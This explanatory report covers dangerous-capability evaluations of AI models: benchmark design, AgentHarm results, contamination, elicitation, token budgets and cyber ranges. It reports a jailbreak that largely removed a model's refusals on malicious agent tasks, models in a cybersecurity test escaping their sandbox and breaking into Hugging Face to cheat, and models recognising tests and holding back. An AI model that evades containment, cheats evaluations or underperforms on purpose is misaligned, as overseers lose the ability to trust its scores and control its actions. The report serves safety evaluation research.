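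The choice of baseline can determine the result. Suppose a third group uses last year's model and succeeds 15 times out of 100. The new model's success rate is then 12 percentage points higher than a search engine's but only 3 points higher than last year's model's. NIST recommends counting existing models among the tools an actor already has, while Gupta and colleagues gave their control group internet access through a traditional search engine.

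Comparing a model with its predecessor shows the effect of one release, but a developer who makes only that comparison can miss a large total change. If each release raises a criminal's success rate by 3 percentage points and the threshold for concern is a 10-point rise, no single release reaches the threshold, yet ten releases raise the rate by 30 points. Including a group with access only to the internet in every trial would reveal the accumulated rise.

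### Grading and thresholds

Evaluators can grade an attempt by comparing it with a known correct answer, having an expert or another model apply a rubric, or checking its effect on the test environment. In the fraud trial, a program can check whether the imitation bank received a payment order. The evaluator may give partial credit, with one point each for reaching the right person, naming a real supplier, answering questions consistently with the records and winning approval. Partial credit shows how close a failed attempt came. But a volunteer who always earned only the first three points would score 75% without obtaining any money, so the evaluator should report completed frauds separately.

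A rubric needs a reliable judge. The automated judge that Jin and colleagues used for FUSE rated models as more resistant to pressure than human experts did, and as more harmful once they gave in. Its resistance scores were 17 points above the experts' on conversations it considered safe and 40 points above on those it considered unsafe, so subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct them.

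Human judges need checks too. Gupta and colleagues did not tell their experts which plans came from people using the model, and they brought in another expert when two disagreed widely.

The evaluator also has to decide in advance what result would cause alarm. She might require that the gain over the internet-only group be at least 10 points, and that chance alone would produce a gain that large less than 5% of the time. The 12-point gain meets both conditions. If the developer could choose the threshold after seeing the result, it could pick 15 points and declare the model safe.

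To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues fixed their criteria before collecting data. They counted a gain as material only if it was statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons and amounted to at least a tenth of the scale. The gain also had to appear both when people wrote plans from scratch with the model and when they used the model to revise plans they had written without it.

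Combining these conditions reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real effect, which Vaccaro and colleagues consider the worse mistake. Requiring a fixed minimum gain can also miss a large uplift ratio, such as a ninefold rise in a plan's estimated chance of success from 1% to 9%.

### AgentHarm

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents carry out openly malicious requests. It has 110 tasks in eleven categories, including fraud, cybercrime, harassment and disinformation. Each task comes in four versions, with or without full details and with or without a hint about the first action, which makes 440 in all. A task requires between two and eight tools, usually in a particular order. In one fraud task, the agent has to find a forger and email an order for a fake passport.

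The tools were simulated, so the search tool returned prepared results and the email tool sent nothing. This made the tasks safe and cheap to run, but also easier than real crimes. Andriushchenko and colleagues say that their test measures basic competence and that the ability to do its tasks is not dangerous in itself.

Each malicious task had a harmless counterpart that needed similar actions. In the harmless version of the passport task, the agent had to find a consulate and email it to report a lost passport. Models almost never refused the harmless versions, so those scores measure what a model could do when it did not refuse.

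Most of the scoring relied on fixed checks, such as whether the email went to the right address. An agent could earn partial credit. A language model judged only narrow points, such as whether the email requested a passport, and a separate judge counted refusals. The models below, all long superseded, received the requests directly, with no attempt to manipulate them.

| Model | Refused | Average score, all malicious tasks | Average score, tasks not refused | Average score, harmless versions |
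|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.8% | 62.2% | 62.7% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% | 90.1% | 89.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% | 91.0% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.4% | 15.7% | 69.5% | 64.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% | 83.0% | 77.7% |

Mistral Large 2 attempted nearly every task and did most of them well. GPT-4o scored lower overall than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only because it refused about half the tasks. On the tasks it attempted, it scored 90%, compared with 63% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The older model more often invented details, failed to recover from errors, and took several actions at once when one depended on the result of another. Developers try to remove ordinary mistakes like these, and doing so made the newer model better at the malicious tasks as well.

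Refusals also depended on the setting. GPT-4o refused 50% of requests that required it to act through tools, compared with 72.7% of similar requests that needed only a written answer. The researchers suggest that developers had concentrated refusal training on conversations. Adding a plain instruction to refuse malicious requests raised GPT-4o's refusal rate on the main test from 48.9% to 82.6%, and Mistral Large 2's from 1.1% to 32.7%.

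The researchers then tried a jailbreak, which raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall score from 13.5% to 68.7%. On the tasks it no longer refused, the model scored 81.9%, almost the same as on the harmless versions. Souly's earlier StrongREJECT study had found jailbreaks that damaged a model's performance, but this jailbreak barely reduced it.

AgentHarm used only English requests and did not let the user reply after the first message. Its checks could also miss a valid but unexpected way of completing a task. A high score is evidence that a model would carry out simple malicious tasks, but not that it could defraud people who ask questions, like the bookkeepers in the invented trial.

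### What later suites have added

Later suites added longer conversations and more realistic tools. According to Jin and colleagues, OpenAgentSafety gives agents real tools and found that individually safe steps could add up to an unsafe outcome. Another suite, SandboxBench, tests whether an agent stays inside the isolated environment meant to contain it.

FUSE (Jin and colleagues, September 2026) combines tests that researchers usually run on different models and score in different ways. To add a subject, an evaluator supplies knowledge questions, scenarios for an automated adversary, open-ended harmful requests and a grading rubric. The rest of the procedure is the same for every subject. In the chemical and biological version, the adversary presses the model for five rounds and adapts to its replies. DeepSeek-V4-Pro briefly refused one hazardous request in the first round but answered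 it in full by the fifth, which a test that ended at the first refusal would have missed.

FUSE also combines how often a model withholds an answer with how harmful its answers are:

expected harm = (1 − share of requests withheld) × average severity of answers

GPT-3.5 Turbo answered every request, with an average severity of 69.6 out of 100, so its expected harm was 69.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro withheld answers to 10.5% of requests, but the answers it gave averaged 77.1, so its expected harm was 69.0. As with the invented models A and B, the two scores are nearly equal even though one model answered more often and the other gave more severe answers, so Jin and colleagues report both factors. Expected harm is measured in rubric points and is not the probability of real harm.

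Filters complicate the comparison. The service returned nothing for 17% of the requests to Claude Opus 4.8, and the model visibly refused another 1%. Counting the empty replies as safe gives an expected harm of 63.9, which describes the service customers use. Assuming the model would have answered those requests as harmfully as the others gives 77.2, which is an estimate for the model without the filter.

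FUSE tests hazardous knowledge less directly. Only 304 of its 3,773 knowledge questions concern specific hazards, and the rest cover background science. Scoring the models on only those 304 left their ranking much the same, but 265 of the questions are about chemistry, so they provide little evidence about biology.

### Choosing between the kinds of test

The table gives a rough comparison of the four kinds of test. Individual tests vary a good deal, especially those for agents.

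| Kind of test | Cost | Speed | Realism | Repeatability | Danger from the test material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Low | Minutes or hours | Low | High | High if the answer key contains hazardous facts |
| Agent working alone | Low with imitation tools, high with large simulated networks | Minutes to days | Moderate | High if the environment resets | Low with imitation tools, higher with working attack code |
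| Trial with people | High | Weeks or months | Highest | Low | High if participants produce usable plans |
| Expert probing | Moderate to high | Days or weeks | Depends on the expert | Low | High if transcripts contain hazardous answers |

In September 2024, running AgentHarm's public tasks on GPT-4o cost about $1 to $4, and the main evaluations took around ten minutes. Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 participants. About a third of the participants wrote two plans, which left roughly 700 plans to grade. Experts graded each plan at least four times, making about 2,800 assessments in total.

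NIST recommends starting with tests that take few resources and moving to ones that take more if the results are worrying or unclear. It warns that a danger suggested by a simple benchmark may not appear under more realistic conditions. For the invoice fraud, the evaluator could first have the model write to simulated bookkeepers, and recruit volunteers only if the model did well. A poor result would not rule out uplift, though, since a model that fails alone may still help a person commit the fraud.

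Even the most realistic kind of test has limits. The plans in Gupta and colleagues' trial could not be carried out, so the experts had to estimate whether they would have worked.

### Why evaluators keep questions private

Publishing a test lets others check it, but it may also spread hazardous information. An answer key on weapons would collect correct facts in one place, so Jin and colleagues give only vetted researchers access to FUSE's hazardous prompts and answers. AgentHarm's imitation tools carry less risk, and its creators published most of the tasks, though they acknowledged that someone could use them to improve a harmful agent.

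Publication can also spoil the score. Developers train models on large amounts of text from the internet, and if that text includes the test, a model may reproduce answers it has memorised. Researchers call this contamination. Suppose a model can work out 40% of the answers and has memorised a random 20% of them. Its expected score is:

0.20 + (0.80 × 0.40) = 52%

The extra 12 points from contamination would make the model look more capable than it is. An evaluator might accept that error as a precaution, but it could also make a new model look much more capable than its predecessor when its training data had only included more of the test questions. In a test of refusals, contamination can instead make a model look safer than it is. If a developer trains a model to refuse the published requests, it may refuse all of them and still help with similar requests in different words.

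Andriushchenko and colleagues took several precautions with AgentHarm against contamination, in which test tasks end up in a model's training data. The published material includes a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that developers can search for to filter the material out. They also kept 30% of the tasks private and ran them only where the models' developers would not receive the text. If a model later does much better on the public tasks than on the private ones, contamination is a possible cause.

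A gap between a model's public and private scores does not always mean that it has memorised the public tasks. In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 91.0% on the malicious tasks it did not refuse in the public set and 37.4% on those in the private set. Under the jailbreak, when it refused far fewer tasks, it scored 81.9% and 80.7%. The large gap therefore probably came from which few tasks it had agreed to do without the jailbreak, about 39 in the public set and 35 in the private one. GPT-4o's scores on the two sets under the jailbreak also differed by nearly ten points before the tasks were released, so a later gap of that size would not be good evidence of contamination.

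Private questions still go out of date as models improve. A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them. The formula FUSE uses for its four-choice questions shows how this happens:

P(correct) = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

Here a is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty, and 0.25 is the chance of guessing correctly. When ability equals difficulty, the model answers correctly 62.5% of the time. A model whose ability is 4 units above the difficulty is right 98.7% of the time, and one whose ability is 6 units above is right 99.8% of the time, so the question barely distinguishes the two models. In a small FUSE trial on cybersecurity, three models scored between 98.7% and 100% on the knowledge questions, even though their scores for resisting pressure ranged from 31.6 to 61.2.

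Evaluators can replace the easy questions with harder ones. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the same family of statistical methods. They found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer provide useful information, but a harder group still distinguishes between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real risks, so an average over all the tasks would partly hide these gains.

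Even when questions are kept out of training data, a capable agent may look for the answers during the test. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, which CSIS summarises, the models obtained information that helped them cheat. A score obtained by cheating doesn't measure the skill the evaluators meant to test, though the break-in was evidence of skill at attacking real networks.

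## How do evaluators find a model's best performance?

Cheating can make a model's score too high, but a score can also be too low because the test didn't bring out everything the model can do. Suppose a model gets stuck on the second server of the imitation company network. It may lack the skill to go further, but it may also have run out of time, lacked a common piece of software, or refused to write a command it knew. If the evaluator removes these obstacles and the model then retrieves the finance file, it already had the skill.

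A capability score is a lower bound on what a model can do. A failure shows only that the setup used in the test wasn't enough, and a later user with more money or a better idea may get further. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, holds that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the work of getting a model's best performance. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the target at the performance a motivated bad actor could probably get from the model with comparable effort. It also says that there is always some way to improve a model's performance, so evaluators have no clear stopping point.

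### Refusals, tools and agent programs

To measure a model's skill, evaluators have to get past its refusals. According to *Sandbagging*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests on its model Claude Mythos Preview, the company used a helpful-only version for biological tasks because refusals are more likely to lower scores there. GPT-Rosalind-6, which has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra but refuses less, scored fifteen points higher on tacit knowledge questions, which gives a rough idea of the effect. A version that never refused might have scored higher still.

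The tools and the program around the model can matter even more. Critics of developers' testing cite a set of cybersecurity tests on which Meta reported weak performance. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation and raised the score from 5% to 100%.

An attacker can make such improvements cheaply. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) started with an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model that newer ones have since overtaken. With one attempt at each puzzle, it solved 58% of 36 security puzzles from a high-school competition. The researchers then tried to improve the agent with a budget of eight hours on a specialised processor, which cost less than $36, and no help from experts or stronger models. They tried more attempts, more steps per attempt, revised instructions, a better agent program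 and further training. The best result was over 81%, a relative improvement of more than 40%.

To improve the agent program, the evaluators had the same model propose changes and tested each version on 54 practice puzzles. The resulting programs were better than the original, but the gains were erratic because a score on so few puzzles doesn't reliably show which changes helped.

### Larger computing budgets

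Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An agent uses tokens whenever it reasons, issues a command or reads the result, so evaluators limit how many it can use per attempt to control costs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has measured how much capability evaluators miss because of these limits.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes tests with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. Recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If S(t) is the success rate with t tokens, t₀ is a starting budget and b is the gain from one doubling, then:

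S(t) = S(t₀) + b × log₂(t / t₀)

AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those points, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. Gaining another 25 points would take a further 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since a success rate can't exceed 100%.

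In the actual tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens but not with 10 million, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as failures. At the 50-million limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A criminal could easily afford that, but an evaluator has to pay for many tasks and several runs of each.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*) tested ten models on 71 security puzzles and found that all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. They counted a model as still improving if its most recent gain was equivalent to at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. This threshold is low, since a gain of about 0.3 points from the last doubling of tokens meets it.

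They also tested five models on The Last Ones, a 32-step task on a simulated network. Three were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest had levelled off, probably because it lacked the skill to continue. The newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had also levelled off, but probably because it already completed most of the steps. A model that stops improving with more tokens is therefore not necessarily weak.

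Token limits affect the longest tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. An expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates how long a task, measured in human time, a model can complete with an 80% success rate. For the best current models on security puzzles, that estimate rises from about 2 hours to 14 when the budget increases from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million.

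Newer models gain more from a larger token budget, so testing with a small one also makes progress look slower. Among models released over the past year, the trend in task length was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If task length seemed to double every five months on the small budget, it would double about every three months on the large one.

A larger token budget doesn't improve performance on every task. McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, from 16,000 tokens to 10 million, and the score rose by only 0.3 points. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. A model often can't check whether a laboratory plan or a persuasive message would work, so evaluators can't assume that the cybersecurity results apply to biology or fraud.

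The right budget also depends on the threat model. AISI describes a measure proposed by Irregular, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a $1 run succeeds 1% of the time, a $10 run 25% and a $50 run 30%. The cost per success is then $100, $40 and about $167, respectively. A criminal short of money would choose the $10 runs. A state that cares about one target might pay for the $50 runs, so an evaluator worried about states should test at the larger budget.

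### Repeated attempts

How much a model gains from repeated attempts depends on whether it varies them. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers on five tests outside cybersecurity, and the average gain over the first answer ranged from 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects, the gain was 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when they were not.

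Wei and colleagues point out that attackers on computer systems often get this feedback without extra effort. But a live target may not allow many attempts, so a test that resets the network after every failure can overstate what the same agent would achieve against one. The score is a lower bound only for attackers who get at least as many attempts as the test allowed.

Pass@k can also underestimate an attacker who learns from each failure. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, the model did better when it revised its instructions after a failed attempt than when it started over.

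Longer runs and more attempts both use tokens, so their gains don't simply add up. When McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed budget among ten short attempts, the average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did better with one long attempt.

### Further training

Evaluators can also train a model on the kind of task they want to test. Wei and colleagues trained the model on 33 successful attempts at their practice puzzles. After five passes through this data, the model did better on the separate test puzzles, however many attempts it had. After ten passes, it did better on the practice puzzles in a single attempt, but its attempts had become more alike and it gained less from extra attempts.

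A higher score after training may mean that the training revealed a skill the model already had or taught it a new one. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks, warns that better demonstrations can themselves improve performance. Whether the skill is new doesn't matter if attackers could do the same training, as anyone can with a model whose parameters are public, but it matters more when they can only send requests to a company's service.

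*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) notes that training doesn't help estimate how much tools or an agent program would add, or what a very large training run could teach. An evaluator who wants a realistic maximum has to combine several methods.

### Do developers try hard enough?

Critics say that developers put too little effort into elicitation and publish too little for outsiders to judge it. Their examples come from reports on models that are now out of date. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic obtained a score of 0.21 from a version of Claude Sonnet and 0.24 from its successor. METR had already obtained 0.51 from the older version, so the gap between the two evaluators' scores for that model was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two versions. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on another AI research test, then recalculated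 the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

Developers now publish more about some parts of their testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports scores at several levels of reasoning effort instead of a single score, so readers can see whether performance is still rising at the highest level. But readers can't tell from these scores how much performance would improve with better tools or further training.

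Developers also sometimes go well beyond fixed tests. In Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the decisive evidence comes from expert-led testing, where Astra found and combined previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines the Critical level partly by the ability to do this in many such systems without human intervention. Here OpenAI's own efforts led it to a more alarming conclusion about its model.

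Evaluators can answer the critics by adding a safety margin. *Safety case template for frontier AI* recommends conservative thresholds to allow for weak elicitation, but the margin has to be larger than the improvement the evaluators missed. Suppose they think a model is dangerous if it can score 60% on some test, and they set the threshold at 45%. A model that scores 40% passes, but a gain like the one Wei and colleagues achieved for less than $36 would raise its score to about 63%.

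Real results can fall just as close to a threshold. Even with refusals counted as successes, GPT-6 Astra missed the indicative threshold on one of OpenAI's four biology tests by less than nine points, a gap that better elicitation might have closed. The miss mattered little because Astra exceeded the other three thresholds.

Developers can also set an early-warning threshold below the real one, to give themselves time for closer testing and stronger safeguards. This works only if test scores keep rising as models improve toward the danger level. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's clearest tests of AI research ability have saturated, so they no longer measure improvement.

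The real threshold also has to stay the same. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but it lets a model become more helpful to an attacker before the threshold applies.

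Outside testers check the developer's own work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026. The reviewers drew on a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of their questions. This kind of access helps reviewers assess a developer's reasoning, but they also need records of what the evaluators tried in order to judge the elicitation. *Safety case template for frontier AI* recommends giving independent reviewers the transcripts of individual runs.

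Outside testers can reach different conclusions from the developer. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, compared the results in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's tests showed very little progress in biology since GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur Research, an outside tester, found large improvements. SecureBio found some gains and some losses. In cybersecurity, AISI placed the model among the most capable, while Irregular's results showed no improvement over the model's predecessor.

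Averaging such results would be a mistake when evaluators want to know whether a model has a dangerous ability, because one tester's failure to draw out the ability doesn't cancel another's success in a sound test. Since testers can disagree in this way, a low score from a single team, inside or outside the developer, is weak evidence that the ability is absent.

### When a model recognises the test

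Recent models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may not show their full ability. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI saw more signs of this recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, that the setup was poor, or that the model held back. Larger budgets and better tools address a poor setup, but they may not change the score of a model that holds back.

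Suppose an evaluator thinks before a test that there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A model without it would score low 95% of the time. A model with it would score low 20% of the time because of imperfect elicitation. After a low score, the chance that the model has the ability is:

(0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

If the possibility of holding back raises a capable model's chance of scoring low from 20% to 50%, the same low score leaves a 34% chance that the model has the ability. A high score obtained without cheating is as alarming as before.

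Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra's biology results were weak because the model held back. Differences between the testers' tasks or methods could also explain the results, and the scores alone can't show which explanation is right. Evaluators can partly check for holding back by training the model to do the task well, which may make it stop. *Safety case template for frontier AI* argues that a model could resist such training only after a sudden, large jump in ability. It suggests watching for such jumps across a family of models, which works only if the earlier scores were accurate.

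## How well can models carry out cyberattacks?

The strongest models of late 2026 can take over a simulated company network with good security settings when nobody is defending it. They can also find previously unknown flaws in widely used software, though they still fail against the best-protected targets. Cyberattacks are easier to test than most harms because a program can check whether an attack worked, so evaluators rarely need a judge's opinion.

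Evaluators use three main kinds of test. Capture-the-flag puzzles test a single skill, such as finding the weakness in one website. In exploit development tests, the model has to turn a flaw in real software into an exploit, a working way to make the software do something its owner forbids. On a cyber range, the model has to combine many skills, decide what to try next and recover from mistakes over hours of work.

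### Puzzles with a hidden flag

AISI tests models on 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks cover skills such as attacking websites, breaking encryption and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Models have improved quickly on these tasks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks, and that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025.

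By spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 71.4% on the expert-level puzzles, compared with 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI had earlier reported 73% for Mythos Preview, 4.4 points above its later score. That difference is larger than GPT-5.5's 2.8-point lead, so the results don't show whether GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview was better.

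Puzzles are much simpler than real attacks. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI began building its own ranges because public puzzles lacked realism and complexity and rarely included the monitoring a defender would have. A puzzle also gives the model a hint, since someone must have planted a weakness for it to find.

### Measuring progress by task length

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes how AISI also uses its short tasks to estimate how long a task a model can complete reliably. AISI measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It uses a model's success rates on all the tasks to estimate the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. This was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a limit of 2.5 million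 tokens per task.

A simple curve shows how such an estimate works:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time an expert would need, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b controls how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 80% gives t = h × 0.25^(1/b). If h is four hours and b is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks. If b is 2, the curve is steeper and the task length for 80% success rises to two hours.

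In November 2025 AISI estimated that the task length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering. The revision raises the estimated yearly growth in task length from a factor of about 2.8 to about 5.9. The revised estimate is based on few models, but it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one was left out.

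Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not say whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because the two models had saturated its tasks. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

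The curve shows why AISI needs some failures to estimate a model's limit. With b = 1, a model that succeeds half the time on 1,000-hour tasks would solve a 12-hour task 98.8% of the time, and one that succeeds half the time on 10,000-hour tasks would solve it 99.9% of the time. A handful of runs on 12-hour tasks can't distinguish the two models, even though one can handle tasks ten times as long as the other.

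The limit of 2.5 million tokens understates what models can do, but AISI keeps it because models do so well without it that the calculation no longer works. The limit also allows comparisons between older and newer models.

Other estimates also put the doubling time at a few months. AISI calculates that METR's results on software tasks imply a doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested offensive security skills with the help of ten professional experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that would take an expert about three hours. However, Lyptus based its study on METR's method, so all three estimates could share a weakness even though they agree.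 For example, if models are unusually good at self-contained tasks, all three estimates may overstate how well models would handle a long, messy job.

### Attacks on real software

ExploitBench and ExploitGym test whether a model can develop exploits. *GPT-6 Astra Scored 100% on an AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra scored only 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to *GPT-6 Astra Security Implications* (Howroyd, 2026).

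OpenAI counted the best of five attempts at each flaw, so Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench doesn't mean that its exploits always worked. ExploitBench can't measure further improvement when scored this way, but ExploitGym still can.

An attack is harder when the attacker must first find the flaw. The security firm Irregular tests this with FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current software and hardware. The model receives a goal that the evaluators can verify, but nobody has planted a weakness or worked out a route in advance. Some challenges may require finding a new flaw, while others may require only exploiting a known one in a realistic setup. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

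| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular assigned the difficulty levels by predicting how hard each challenge would be, and the results match them poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Experts can evidently misjudge what will be difficult for a model, so the failures at the Elite level are better evidence about those particular targets than about everything an expert would call very difficult. GPT-6.2 Astra also solved none of the fifteen hardest challenges in Irregular's later tests.

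During the tests, GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. Contamination is unlikely to explain these successes, because a model can't have memorised answers that nobody had published.

The zero-days differed in how much damage they could do. One, in a widely used database system, would let an attacker with network access to the server run commands on it. Another, in a common browser, let Astra run its own code inside the program. Irregular had switched off the layer that normally isolates web content from the rest of the computer, so a real attacker would need a second flaw to get past it. A third, on an up-to-date phone, let an app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them. Irregular is reporting the flaws to those responsible for the products.

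Irregular also runs CyScenarioBench, which has ten long scenarios where a model must plan an operation, adapt it and recover from failures. GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

### The first simulated networks

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. An expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, which has planted weaknesses and no active defenders, and it isn't penalized for setting off an alarm.

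In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Since the three successful attempts covered all 32 steps, the seven failed ones must have averaged just under 18, slightly more than half of the attack.

Because errors compound over 32 steps, a small gain in reliability could double the number of completed attacks. If a single failure ended the run, a model would need to succeed at about 96.3% of steps to complete the attack 30% of the time, and at about 98.4% to complete it 60% of the time. In real runs, a model can often retry a failed step, so it can reach the same completion rates with a lower success rate per step.

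AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. With so few runs, that result alone is weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally good, nine successes in twenty runs would split at least this unevenly by chance about 37% of the time. GPT-5.5 completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts according to AISI, or 2 of 10 according to Digital Watch.

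The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. This range simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery, and no model had completed it before. The first version of Mythos Preview had got stuck in the office computers before reaching the industrial equipment, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. The newer version's success is evidence that it had improved. AISI concluded that a model's ability can rise considerably between two versions with the same name, so a developer can't assume that early test results still apply to the version it releases.

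### Zero Energy

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower did not show whether a model could break into a properly secured network. To test this, AISI spent five months developing a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, reviewed the design. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

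Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate sections for corporate work, management and research. Its designers did not deliberately include a route to the goal. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* lists protections that include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and software that watches each machine for attacks.

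AISI gave each model a machine with network access but no login details. The model had to obtain a stored credential for the main administrator account in the research section, which would give it control of the Windows computers there. AISI told the models this goal but gave no hints. Their results are below.

| Model | Successful runs, out of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
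| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra early. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Few criminals would find the typical cost or time an obstacle.

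GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that it is reliable under these conditions. The lowest success rate reasonably consistent with this result is about 78%, calculated the same way as the upper bound for ten failures. For GPT-6 Astra's eleven successes, it is about 76%. Both models succeeded in every completed run, so their success rates can't show which is better, but GPT-6.2 Astra took little more than a third as long and cost about 40% as much.

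The result also depended on a large token budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 50 million, it would probably have recorded at least half of them as failures.

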